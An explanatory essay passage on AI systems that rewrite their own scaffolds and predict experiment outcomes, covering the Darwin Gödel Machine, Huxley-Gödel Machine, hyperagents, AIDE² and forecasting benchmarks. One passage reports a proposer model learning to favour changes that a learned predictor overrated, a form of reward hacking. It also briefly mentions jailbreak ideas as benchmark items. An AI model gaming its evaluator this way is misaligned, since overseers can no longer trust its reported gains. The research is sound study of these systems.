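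The size of the effect also depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. On one view, people should treat their existence as evidence for theories on which more observers exist. This would support the idea that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be more intelligent beings. On other views, one's own existence provides no such support.

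Even a single lucky success shows that foresight was not necessary, so the selection effect does not refute the proof of possibility. It undermines only the inference that a blind search from scratch would probably succeed with 10^41 operations. An AI that can already write programs would not have to search from scratch, and its changes would not have to be blind. Even if producing the first nervous systems took extraordinary luck, the AI would not need the same luck to find a better training method.

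## AI systems that change their own code and test the result

Since 2025, several groups have built systems that, unlike *AutoML-Zero*, search for improvements to themselves. Each consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model instructions, lets it run commands and edit files, and controls what it does next. The scaffold is ordinary code, so a system that is good at editing code can edit its own scaffold, though the language model stays the same.

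Most of these systems run some version of the same loop:

1. An agent proposes a change to the scaffold and writes it into a copy.
2. The changed copy attempts a set of test problems.
3. An evaluator scores the results.
4. The copy goes into an archive, together with its score.
5. The system picks an agent from the archive as the next parent, and the loop starts again.

The hard part is choosing which agent to build on next, because the agent with the highest score is not always the best choice.

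### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the original Gödel machine's proof requirement with tests on programming problems. They began with one simple agent that could run commands and view or replace whole files, but not parts of them.

In each round, a procedure the designers wrote uses a language model to read the parent's test logs and suggest one new feature. The parent adds this feature to its own code to produce a child. The child first attempts 10 problems. If it has stopped working or can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Children that do well enough attempt 50 more problems, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest go on to 200.

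The system picks parents at random, but favours agents that score well and have few working children. An agent that scores 30% and has one child may have a better chance of being picked than an agent that scores 40% and has ten. Every agent in the archive has some chance, however low its score.

The agents can change their tools, their instructions and the order in which they do things, but not the language model, the benchmark, the archive, the rule for picking parents, or the procedure that turns test logs into suggestions.

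One run took about two weeks and produced 80 new agents. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing problems in existing Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace short pieces of text. They also began making several attempts at a problem and having a language model pick the best.

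Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts missing. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 problems.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always changes the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

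The version without an archive hardly improved, but the missing archive may not be the only reason. That version also lacked selection, because it built on its latest agent even when that agent was worse than the one before. The version that always picks the best scorer is a fairer comparison, and it finished about ten points behind the full system on SWE-bench. So it seems to help to build on some agents that are not currently the best.

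The gains carried over unevenly to other language models. When Zhang and colleagues tested the scaffolds from the SWE-bench run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 19.0% with the first scaffold to 59.5% with the best. With the scaffolds from the Polyglot run, it rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Some of the Polyglot changes probably fixed weaknesses of o3-mini, the model used in that run's tests.

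All these scores are low by current standards. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified have since reached 95.0%, as companies released stronger models. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not have produced that kind of gain, because it does not retrain its own model.

### When the best ancestor has a lower score

The line of agents that led to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench result included two that scored worse than their parents. A system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded both.

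In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between an agent's present score and the best score any of its descendants will reach. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.285 on a SWE-bench sample and 0.383 on Polyglot. For the system introduced in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), it was 0.444 and 0.274 respectively. An agent's present score therefore only weakly predicts how well its best descendant will do.

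This matters for foresight because a change can help in two ways. It can make the agent score higher now, which a test can show. It can also lead to better agents later, but that depends on further changes nobody has written yet, so even a perfectly accurate test of the present agent wouldn't settle it.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine tries to do better by scoring an agent together with all of its descendants, a group biologists call a clade. The score is the number of tests the clade's members have passed divided by the number they have attempted.

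For example, suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests, and its two children pass 24 each. Agent B passes only 24, but its children pass 33 and 36. A has the higher score, but its clade has passed 78 of 180 tests, or 43%, while B's has passed 93 of 180, or 52%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore usually build on B. Its choice is partly random, so it sometimes picks an agent that has taken few tests.

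Wang and colleagues checked whether this measure predicts the success of descendants. To avoid using the best descendant's score to predict itself, they left out the whole branch containing it and predicted from the others. The correlation was 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot.

These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller (0.512 against 0.406 for the Darwin Gödel Machine), although on Polyglot it is larger. Each system's figure also comes from the agents it produced, so the predictions were about different agents. The finding that present scores predict poorly seems more secure than the exact size of the improvement.

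The clade measure provides a form of return foresight. Once an agent has a few children, the system can expect further work on that agent's lineage to produce better or worse results than work on another. The measure cannot identify a good stepping stone in advance, because a new agent has no descendants and the system has only the agent's own score to go on.

Wang and colleagues also proved that a system that knew the true potential of every clade could make the same choices as the original Gödel machine. Their proof assumes, among other things, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. But the true potential of a clade depends on what its future members will be like, so a real system can only estimate it.

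In a direct comparison, all three systems started from an agent that solved 24 of 60 SWE-bench problems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34, the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32, and the third system's solved 30, although errors cut its run short. These differences are small, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half as much computing time as the Darwin Gödel Machine, 517 processor-hours against 1,231. Some of this saving came from running tests and rewrites in parallel and from dropping weak agents after a few failures.

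Later systems have continued to make the search more efficient. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes one that uses the clade measure to credit changes that do not immediately raise scores. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) started from the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent and reached 35.1% on Polyglot in 30 steps, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 30.7% after 80. A different language model proposed the changes, so the search method may not explain the whole difference.

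### Editing the procedure that proposes changes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure that suggests new features stays fixed, and its designers wrote it specifically for programming. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work that the evaluator scores, and a meta agent, which can rewrite the whole program, including itself. In the main experiments, the hyperagent still could not change the tests or the rule for picking parents.

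An agent that gets better at programming may also get better at editing its own code, but one that gets better at writing poetry probably won't. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried hyperagents on tasks outside programming. In one, the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In another, it wrote the reward function for a simulated four-legged robot, the formula used to score the robot's performance during training.

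Each version ran five times, and the scores given here are medians. After 100 rounds, the hyperagents predicted 71% of the conference decisions correctly, and their score on the robot task had risen from 0.060 to 0.372. When the original meta agent made every change, the scores were 0% on the conference task and 0.213 on the robot task. Without an archive, they were 0% and 0.116.

The scores of 0% exaggerate the difference. The first task agent scored 0% because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the early progress was learning to use the right one. A tougher comparison was with a Darwin Gödel Machine whose suggestion procedure people had rewritten by hand for the new tasks. It scored 59% and 0.348. The hyperagents scored higher on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. They roughly matched the human engineering, which is still notable because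 they started with a very simple meta agent.

The meta agents had added useful tools for themselves. One was a program that recorded the scores of successive versions and calculated whether the scores were improving. Another was a memory for conclusions and plans, which later versions could read before making their own changes.

In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) use a similar arrangement to design optimisation algorithms. One agent edits the instructions that guide both itself and a second agent, which then edits the algorithm.

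### Eight days of AIDE²

In July 2026 the company Weco published results from AIDE², a system that improves an AI research agent called AIDE. AIDE does tasks such as building machine-learning models. An outer agent rewrites AIDE's code, tests the new version, and keeps it only if it beats the best version so far.

Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software consultancy's account of Weco's report, says that the system ran for eight days and 100 steps. It kept seven successive improvements and rejected roughly 90% of the proposed changes. Every test had a fixed budget in dollars, so a new version couldn't win just by using more computing power.

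The two strongest versions from the eight-day run outperformed the version of AIDE that Weco's staff had spent two years improving by hand. They did so on three sets of tasks that the system had not used for selection, including weather forecasting, which is better evidence of a general improvement than a higher score on the problems used for selection. However, Weco made this comparison itself, between its own products.

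One of the two had cut its prompts to a sixteenth of their length and used the savings to search more. It also chose which draft solutions to develop by a new rule that Weco's staff had not tried.

AIDE² found these improvements even though it always had to beat its previous best. The Darwin Gödel Machine did worse under a similar rule, so AIDE² may have missed some good stepping stones. But its success shows that a system can make considerable progress without them.

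### How blind the search is

These changes are not blind variation, because a language model trained on a vast amount of human-written code and text proposes each one. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier self-modifying systems had to search through low-level code or the raw numbers inside a neural network. Language models make this search much smaller because they can leave out most of the changes that make no sense.

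The notes one hyperagent left in its memory show how this guidance works. Version 55 predicted 63% of the conference decisions correctly, but it was too harsh and accepted only 25% of the papers. Version 64 accepted 53% and was right 61% of the time. The agent noted that it should combine version 55's critical reasoning with version 64's balance, which is the sort of diagnosis Turing hoped an experimenter would make.

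But a later version accepted 94% of the papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The agent concluded that an earlier change had overcorrected, and it wrote stricter criteria for rejecting papers. The diagnosis behind the earlier change had been sensible, but the agent needed the test to find out that the change had gone too far.

Other results suggest that these systems have only a modest ability to foresee the outcomes of their changes. Only 51.3% of the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on SWE-bench could still do basic code editing. AIDE² tried several well-known search methods, including genetic algorithms, which a model had proposed, presumably as promising changes. It rejected them because they did worse within the budget.

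The most direct test of how much the language model's knowledge contributes would be to replace its changes with random ones. The main comparisons in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and *Hyperagents* don't include this test. Random changes to a long program would probably break it nearly every time. *AutoML-Zero* succeeded with random changes, but its programs were short and it could test enormous numbers of them.

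*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, a paper described in Clauday's *The week AI started rewriting the papers*, offers some evidence about weaker proposers. It separates the model that writes an improvement to a scaffold from the model that uses it. A model with nine billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, wrote updates about as useful as those from the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

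If this holds more widely, a proposer needs some competence but not exceptional insight, because testing can make up for much of what it lacks. That supports the view that improvement doesn't require much foresight. But it also suggests that a more intelligent proposer would not make such loops much faster, which weakens the case for expecting them to accelerate. Alternatively, easy improvements may be within reach of any competent model, and the stronger model's advantage may appear only once those run out.

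These systems partly rearrange what people already know. Programmers are familiar, for example, with making several attempts and picking the best. But nobody specified which of the many familiar ideas would work together in a particular scaffold. The proposer could not reliably predict this, and the systems found it by testing.

### Whether the improver improves

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" are used for very different ambitions. In particular, improvement can be repeated without being recursive, as when one fixed program improves a product 20 times in a row.

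*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* excludes systems in which a separate, fixed agent does all the improving. This requirement is reasonable but not enough for recursive self-improvement, because an agent might edit its own code many times and get better at the test problems without getting better at editing itself.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues assumed that an agent that programs better will also be better at improving its own code. The weak correlations Wang and colleagues found give reason to doubt that the two abilities are so closely linked. The version in which the original agent wrote every change provides more direct evidence. It raised the SWE-bench score from 20% to 39%, so 19 of the full system's 30 points of improvement did not require a better improver. The other 11 points may have come from recursion. The full system also produced working children more often (51.3% compared with 32.5%).

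This is some evidence of recursive improvement, but it seems to come from a single SWE-bench run of each version. On the Polyglot sample, the ten-point gap is only five problems. The full system averaged 40.7% over three runs on that sample, with little variation, so its own score was probably not a fluke.

The experiments with hyperagents are a cleaner test. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on the conference and robot tasks and gave them the new task of building an agent that grades solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The meta agent could no longer change itself. It had 50 attempts to produce a better task agent, and the researchers measured how much the best one improved on the starting agent.

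The original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0, while the experienced hyperagents gained 0.630 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an experienced hyperagent also brings its old task agent along, which might have been a better starting point. So the researchers transferred the two parts separately:

- With only the experienced meta agent, the gain was 0.620.
- With only the experienced task agent, it was 0.100.

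Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the meta agents, the part that makes improvements. They had become better at improving other agents, including for a kind of task they had not worked on before. This is the clearest demonstration of recursive improvement among these systems' results.

These results don't show that improvement speeds up indefinitely, and Zhang and colleagues say they do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The original meta agent was very weak, and the task agent, which it had to improve, again scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. An improver can be much better than that and still be quite ordinary. In another experiment, hyperagents kept changing themselves for 200 rounds. Those that began with experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. Experience had given the first group a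 head start, but the others had nearly caught up.

Weco ran a similar test from a much stronger starting point. In the original eight-day run, a separate outer agent improved the research agent by rewriting it, so the improvement was repeated but not yet recursive. Weco then replaced the outer agent with AIDE47, one of the two strongest versions of the research agent. According to Noqta, AIDE47 levelled off after about 20 steps instead of 40, but its final results were not significantly better.

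iCompaas' *RSI Lab*, a web page about self-improvement loops, sets out how Weco interprets this. Weco claims that AIDE² has reached the level at which a system improves itself more efficiently than people could improve it by hand. It does not claim the next level, "ignition", at which each new version is a better improver than the last for the same budget. Weco places the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and hyperagents lower, as systems that probably improve more slowly than human researchers would improve them. Weco has an obvious interest in that ranking, but its refusal to claim ignition for its own system makes its account more credible.

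Reaching the same result in half the steps could still matter because it would shorten the generation time, which runs from proposing a change to using the improved system. But if each new improver stops at about the same level as the last, a shorter generation time only means reaching that level sooner.

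## Predicting which changes will work before testing them

AIDE² rejected roughly 90% of the changes it tested. An AI with good outcome foresight could predict which changes would work and skip most of those tests. To measure this ability, researchers ask a language model to predict the results of ideas that have already been tested, without showing it those results.

### Choosing between two ideas

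In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. They asked language models to predict which idea in each pair had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. At least one idea in each of the 1,585 test pairs appeared after the models' training data ended, so the answers could not have been in that data.

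Off-the-shelf models did no better than guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got about 52% of the pairs right, even with relevant earlier papers to read. But after Wen and colleagues trained it further on 6,000 older pairs with known results, it got 77% right.

Each model saw every pair twice, once in each order, and got credit only if it picked the right idea both times. Guessing at random each time would score only 25%, so the untrained model's 52% may reflect a little real knowledge.

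Wen and colleagues also compared the trained system with people on 45 difficult pairs from research on language processing. Five experts voted on each pair, and the majority was right on 22, while the system was right on 29. The sample is small, and each expert spent only about nine minutes on a pair. On 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, the system got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the system can judge completely new ideas.

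A small model can learn the task. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model with eight billion parameters on results from public leaderboards. It reached 77.1% under the same strict scoring, while the much larger GPT-5, without that training, reached 61.1%.

However, the test ideas came from the same leaderboards and years as the training ideas. On leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the small model scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. On the pairs that Wen and colleagues collected, the best version of the small model scored 67.5%. So only part of what it had learned applied beyond familiar benchmarks.

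A model can also make good forecasts without being able to explain them. Mule and colleagues trained one version to give reasons, and it justified some choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

### Predicting how much a change will help

A search usually has many candidate changes, and some would help much more than others. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models to predict the size of each change's effect. They used eight small machine-learning tasks, such as detecting toxic comments and estimating New York taxi fares. For each task, three language models proposed and implemented changes to a working program. This produced 288 ideas, 269 of which gave usable results.

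Five models then tried to predict each new score from the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the exact edit to the code. To compare different tasks, Bansal and colleagues expressed every effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the actual effects on that task varied. They scored the models mainly by R², which is 1 if the predictions and outcomes lie exactly on a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

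| Model | R² | Predicted the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

Some predictions were very close. In a task about predicting which requests for a free pizza would succeed, Opus 5.5 predicted that telling the program whether a request named a giver would improve the score by 2.96 standard deviations. The actual improvement was 2.75. But on a task about identifying dog breeds, it predicted that a change to the starting classifier would make the score 1.29 standard deviations worse, and the score improved by 1.00. GPT-6 Astra, which had proposed the change, also expected it to make the score worse.

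Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. More reasoning helped the three strongest models and raised the R² of Opus 5.5 from 0.35 to 0.49. The models' predictions were not biased towards their own ideas.

Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, which makes the figures for direction harder to interpret. In a search where nine changes in ten fail, always predicting failure would be right 90% of the time, so 82% on a more even mixture is better than it may look. But it may be easier to spot ideas that a model designed to fail than to choose among ideas that are all meant to succeed.

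All five models underestimated large effects. For changes that improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. Any sensible forecaster with incomplete information will underestimate large effects, because some of the largest come from things the forecaster could not have known, so these underestimates need not mean the models were too cautious.

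Someone deciding which experiment to run instead needs to know how much improvement to expect from an idea that the model rates highly. The published figures imply that, for Opus 5.5, each extra standard deviation of predicted improvement corresponded to only about 0.8 standard deviations of actual improvement. (The slope in this direction is R² divided by the slope in the other, or 0.49/0.61.) By this measure, the predictions were slightly too extreme.

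Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of the prediction error may come from chance differences between runs. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, estimated the size of this kind of noise. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given earlier results from the same project, and divided each error by the typical change between successive scores. Assuming that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61. They then repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each and estimated that even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. If the trend continues, future models will close 90% of it by about October 2030.

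### Learning foresight from experiments

The trained systems did well at choosing between ideas because they were trained on the outcomes of thousands of earlier comparisons. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined more directly how much past experiments help. They collected records of 2,653 experiments in nine research settings, including training small language models from scratch, teaching a model mathematics, and making a model run faster. Producing the records took the equivalent of nearly 20 years of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

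The researchers measured how accurately a model ranked untested changes, using rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. Without any records, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.506 across five settings. When it could read records of other changes in the same setting, its average rose to 0.774. The model was not retrained, so the improvement came from reading the records.

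Experience also carried over between settings, though less strongly. In a separate test on five ways of training language models from scratch, the model read 244 records from the other four settings and none from the one it had to predict. Its average rank correlation rose from 0.628 to 0.729. When it had to choose three of 16 changes, the records roughly halved the average gain it lost by missing the best one, although they did not help in one of the five settings.

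Past experiments can also mislead. The Nanochat setting already used Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would help there, because most of the most similar changes in other settings had helped, but the variant made the result worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted almost exactly how much worse without any records of past experiments, perhaps because it took into account that Nanochat already used Muon.

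In one setting, Wang, Liu and colleagues compared the benefit of records with that of a better model or more reasoning. Of the 13 language models they tested, the worst with records (0.638) beat the best without them (0.621). Raising Claude Opus 5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning effort improved its rank correlation from 0.609 to 0.648. Giving it the records at the lowest effort raised the correlation to 0.892.

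Predicting which changes will work depends heavily on earlier experiments. This fits Campbell's idea that a search can become more guided as it goes on. It also limits what intelligence can do alone, because a more intelligent model with no relevant experience may predict worse than a less intelligent model that has some.

Other researchers have trained predictors on past runs. *MLE-World* (2026) describes one that predicted the results of machine-learning programs more accurately than much larger general models and used 13 to 1,061 times less computing time. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes a two-billion-parameter model that forecasts how a training run will continue. It beat standard curve-fitting methods on two of three collections of runs that trained models from scratch. On reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, its forecasts were less accurate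 than assuming the score would stay the same.

Predictions can become less accurate as a search moves on. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one language model as a predictor to train a second one to propose better changes. The second model got higher rewards for changes that the predictor expected to work, so the researchers didn't have to test each one. A predictor with a fixed set of 100 records ordered pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time at first, but only 37% of the time by the end of the training, which is worse than chance.

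Two things had gone wrong. The second model was now proposing changes unlike those in the records, and it had learned to propose more of the changes that the predictor overrated. For example, the predictor predicted that one change to Nanochat would help a good deal, but it did harm. That change rose from 30% to 79% of the second model's proposals for Nanochat.

Lin and colleagues remedied this in another version by occasionally running the proposals that the predictor rated highest and adding the results to its records. The predictor's accuracy stayed above 60%, and the share of the harmful change fell to 8%. The second model also ended up proposing better changes than a version trained with the fixed records. An AI that improves itself would probably face the same problem, because each successful change would make it less like the systems on which it learned to predict, so it would have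 to keep testing changes to keep its predictions accurate.

### Research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing problems and experiments before knowing the results. Predicting scores is part of it, but a researcher also has to think of the right experiments and decide when to give up on an approach.

Anthropic tested part of this skill using records of sessions in which its own researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Several Claude models each suggested a next step after seeing only the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggestion or the researcher's actual choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51%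 of the comparisons. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

These figures don't show that the models have better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If 64% and 20% were typical, a model would win most comparisons overall only if researchers had gone wrong at more than two-thirds of all moments. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to predict their results. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since both models were tested on the same moments.

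*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided some of these problems by having agents attempt all 415 proposed experiments, including those ranked last. Six models read recent papers on language processing, proposed small follow-up experiments in groups of five, predicted whether each would reach a target, and ranked them.

The models' predictions were more accurate than a forecast based only on how often such experiments reach their targets. Their first choices were also more likely than a random pick to be the experiment that a panel of AI judges valued most. But Kanke found no evidence that these choices were better than taking whichever experiment the model had written first. One possible explanation is that the models tend to write down their best idea first, in which case their taste would show up mostly in what they propose rather than in how they rank it.

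Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by how much computing an experimenter needs to reach a given result. In their eight research tasks, the model or person tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed AI agent wrote all the code. At least two human experts attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37 times.

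Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months, while their errors in predicting scores have fallen much more gradually. This suggests that efficiency depends on more than accurate prediction, and that much of the recent progress may have come from designing better experiments or learning more from the results. A model can apparently be a better experimenter than an expert while still wrongly predicting the results of many of its experiments.

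These tasks had clear scores and gave quick feedback. In four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn also tried hiding the scoring method from the models, and efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also checked 540 of the models' final solutions for new ideas. Some adapted or combined published methods, but none contained an entirely new component, and neither did any of the human experts' solutions.

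### How much partial foresight is worth

Bansal and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much an imperfect predictor helps. Suppose an AI has 16 candidate changes but can test only one, and their actual effects follow a bell curve. On average, the best of the 16 is about 1.77 standard deviations better than a random pick.

Now suppose the AI runs the candidate that Opus 5.5 rates highest, and R² is 0.49:

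1. The correlation between predictions and outcomes is the square root of 0.49, which is 0.7.
2. The highest of the 16 predictions lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the average prediction.
3. With a correlation of 0.7, the actual effect is on average only 0.7 times as far above the average, so the expected gain is 0.7 × 1.77, or about 1.24.

An AI with no foresight could get the same result by testing several randomly chosen candidates and keeping the best. On average, the best of five is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the best of six is 1.27 above, so the AI would need five or six runs to match what the predictor achieves with one. Even Kimi K3, with an R² of only 0.13, would gain about 0.64 standard deviations from one run, which random choice would need two or three runs to match.

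A perfect predictor would gain the full 1.77 standard deviations from one run, only about 1.4 times as much as Opus 5.5. Choosing at random, an AI would have to run all 16 candidates to do as well. An AI with Opus 5.5's predictive ability could gain about as much from one run by writing 100 candidates instead of 16, because the best of 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and 0.7 × 2.5 is about 1.75. Writing candidates usually takes far fewer resources than running them.

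The model measures gains relative to the average candidate, but a search makes progress only when a candidate improves on the current system. Suppose only one candidate in ten does. A random pick then succeeds 10% of the time, and the candidate that Opus 5.5 rates highest succeeds a little under half the time. A perfect predictor succeeds whenever at least one of the 16 candidates is an improvement, which is about 81% of the time. Perfect foresight may therefore help somewhat more than the factor of 1.4 suggests.

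The calculation also assumes that the candidates are independent, that a run reveals a candidate's true effect, and that R² stays at 0.49. If the 16 candidates are small variations on one idea, the best will not be as far above the rest. R² may also be lower in a real search, where nobody is deliberately proposing bad ideas. Choosing from a much larger pool is riskier, as Lin and colleagues found, because the highest-rated candidates may be the ones that the predictor overrates most. The model covers only one choice, so it leaves out changes whose main benefit is leading to better changes later.

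The assumption that gains follow a bell curve may be the most important one. In some kinds of research, gains are heavy-tailed, meaning that most ideas achieve very little and a few achieve an enormous amount. Suppose that 15 of the 16 candidates would each gain 1 point and the other would gain 100. Choosing with a perfect predictor would gain 100 points, about 14 times the average gain of 7 from a predictor that cannot recognise the exceptional candidate. But if that candidate is easy to recognise, even a mediocre predictor would achieve nearly all of the possible gain. The value of foresight then depends almost entirely on how well it identifies the rare large successes, and R² for ordinary ideas may be a poor measure of that ability.

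Heavy tails also make running many experiments more valuable. If results follow a bell curve, going from 16 random runs to 160 raises the expected best result by only about half. But if one idea in 10,000 is worth more than all the others combined, ten times as many runs make finding it almost ten times as likely.

The results of Bansal and colleagues show some signs of heavy tails. Most of their ideas had effects close to zero, but some had effects of more than three standard deviations, and a bell curve would give only about one such idea among 269. Encouragingly, the models were more often right about the direction of an effect when it was larger. But they were less reliable at identifying which ideas would have large effects, and all the ideas were modest changes to small programs. It is still unclear whether a model could recognise an idea as important as the transformer, the design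 behind today's language models, before anyone had tested it.

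## Costly, noisy and misleading tests

An AI that cannot predict which changes will work has to test them. Testing helps only if the AI can run enough tests and the results are reliable. A test may take too long to run often, a good score may be due to luck, and some changes raise the score without improving the system.

### When testing takes most of the budget

Karpathy's agent could run 700 experiments in two days because it was training a small model. Experiments on larger models are much slower. OpenRSI, a project that sets tasks for AI research agents, lists 18,432 hours on an H100 chip for one run of its pre-training task. Even with 1,000 chips in parallel, 700 runs of that size would take about a year and a half.

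Researchers usually limit the cost of tests by searching with small models and short runs. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a public contest that limited training to 10 minutes on eight H100s, partly so that entries would be easy to check. One OpenRSI run uses as much computing as almost 14,000 of these training runs.

But a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Suppose a new training method starts with a lower error than the old one, but each tenfold increase in model size cuts the old method's error by 20% and the new method's by only 15%. In a large enough model, the old method will have the lower error.

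| Model | Error with old method | Error with new method |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 90 |
| Ten times larger | 80 | 76.5 |
| A hundred times larger | 64 | 65 |

A researcher who tested only the two smaller sizes would probably choose the new method, which is worse at the largest size. But its lead shrinks from 10 points to 3.5 as size increases, so someone who compares several sizes may notice the trend.

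Testing can also take a lot of computation when nobody trains a model. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured how many tokens, or fragments of text, agents used to improve themselves while working through 194 programming and command-line tasks. The agents could change their notes, skills or scaffolds, but not their language models. Three of the self-improvement methods, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, tested changes by rerunning the agent on tasks it had already attempted.

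These tests took 74.8% of the tokens Meta-Harness used for self-improvement, 78.1% of EvoSkill's and 93.6% of RRSI's. When the tokens used for the tasks themselves are included, the tests still took about 48% to 61% of the total. In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it had already kept and 182 million to do the tasks.

The researchers compared these methods with a much simpler one. After every four tasks, the model read excerpts from its recent failures and revised a short note, which it then read before each later task. It never tested whether a revision helped. These are the results for one of the two language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 89 command-line tasks:

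| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 69.7% | 186 |
| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 899 |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 606 |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 763 |
| Untested notes | 78.7% | 215 |

The gap between the notes and Meta-Harness is a single task, so the notes may not be better. But they did at least as well as the three tested methods in all four combinations of model and task set, and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average.

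One reason may be that the tests were uninformative as well as expensive. Meta-Harness and EvoSkill judged changes on only two or four recent tasks. Suppose a change raises an agent's true success rate from 50% to 60%, a large gain. If the old and new versions each attempt four tasks, with independent results, the new version will score higher only about 48% of the time. It will tie about 26% of the time and score lower about 26% of the time. With tests this weak, an AI may do better to act on a sensible diagnosis of its failures than to rely on test scores.

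Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview from a Chinese technology site, describes another way to reduce testing. In a system called ELITE, several agents make different changes to the same parent. The system then reads their code and merges the changes that seem compatible, without scoring each one on tasks. ELITE raised the score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems, from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took almost nine times as long. Reading the code replaced most of the tests during ELITE's search, but the researchers still needed a final test to measure how well it had worked.

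### The best of 100 useless changes

Even a test that is practical to run can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose that 100 changes to a training recipe make no real difference, but scores vary by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of one point. Someone who tries each change once and keeps the best will see an apparent improvement of about 2.5 points on average. This false gain grows with the number of changes tried, and would be about 3.2 points for 1,000 useless changes.

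Repeated runs help because chance differences average out. If the researcher runs every change 25 times, the standard deviation of each average falls to 0.2 points, and the best useless change looks only 0.5 points better. But this takes 2,500 runs. A cheaper plan has two stages:

1. Run each of the 100 changes once and keep the ten with the highest scores.
2. Run those ten another nine times each, and judge them only on the new runs.

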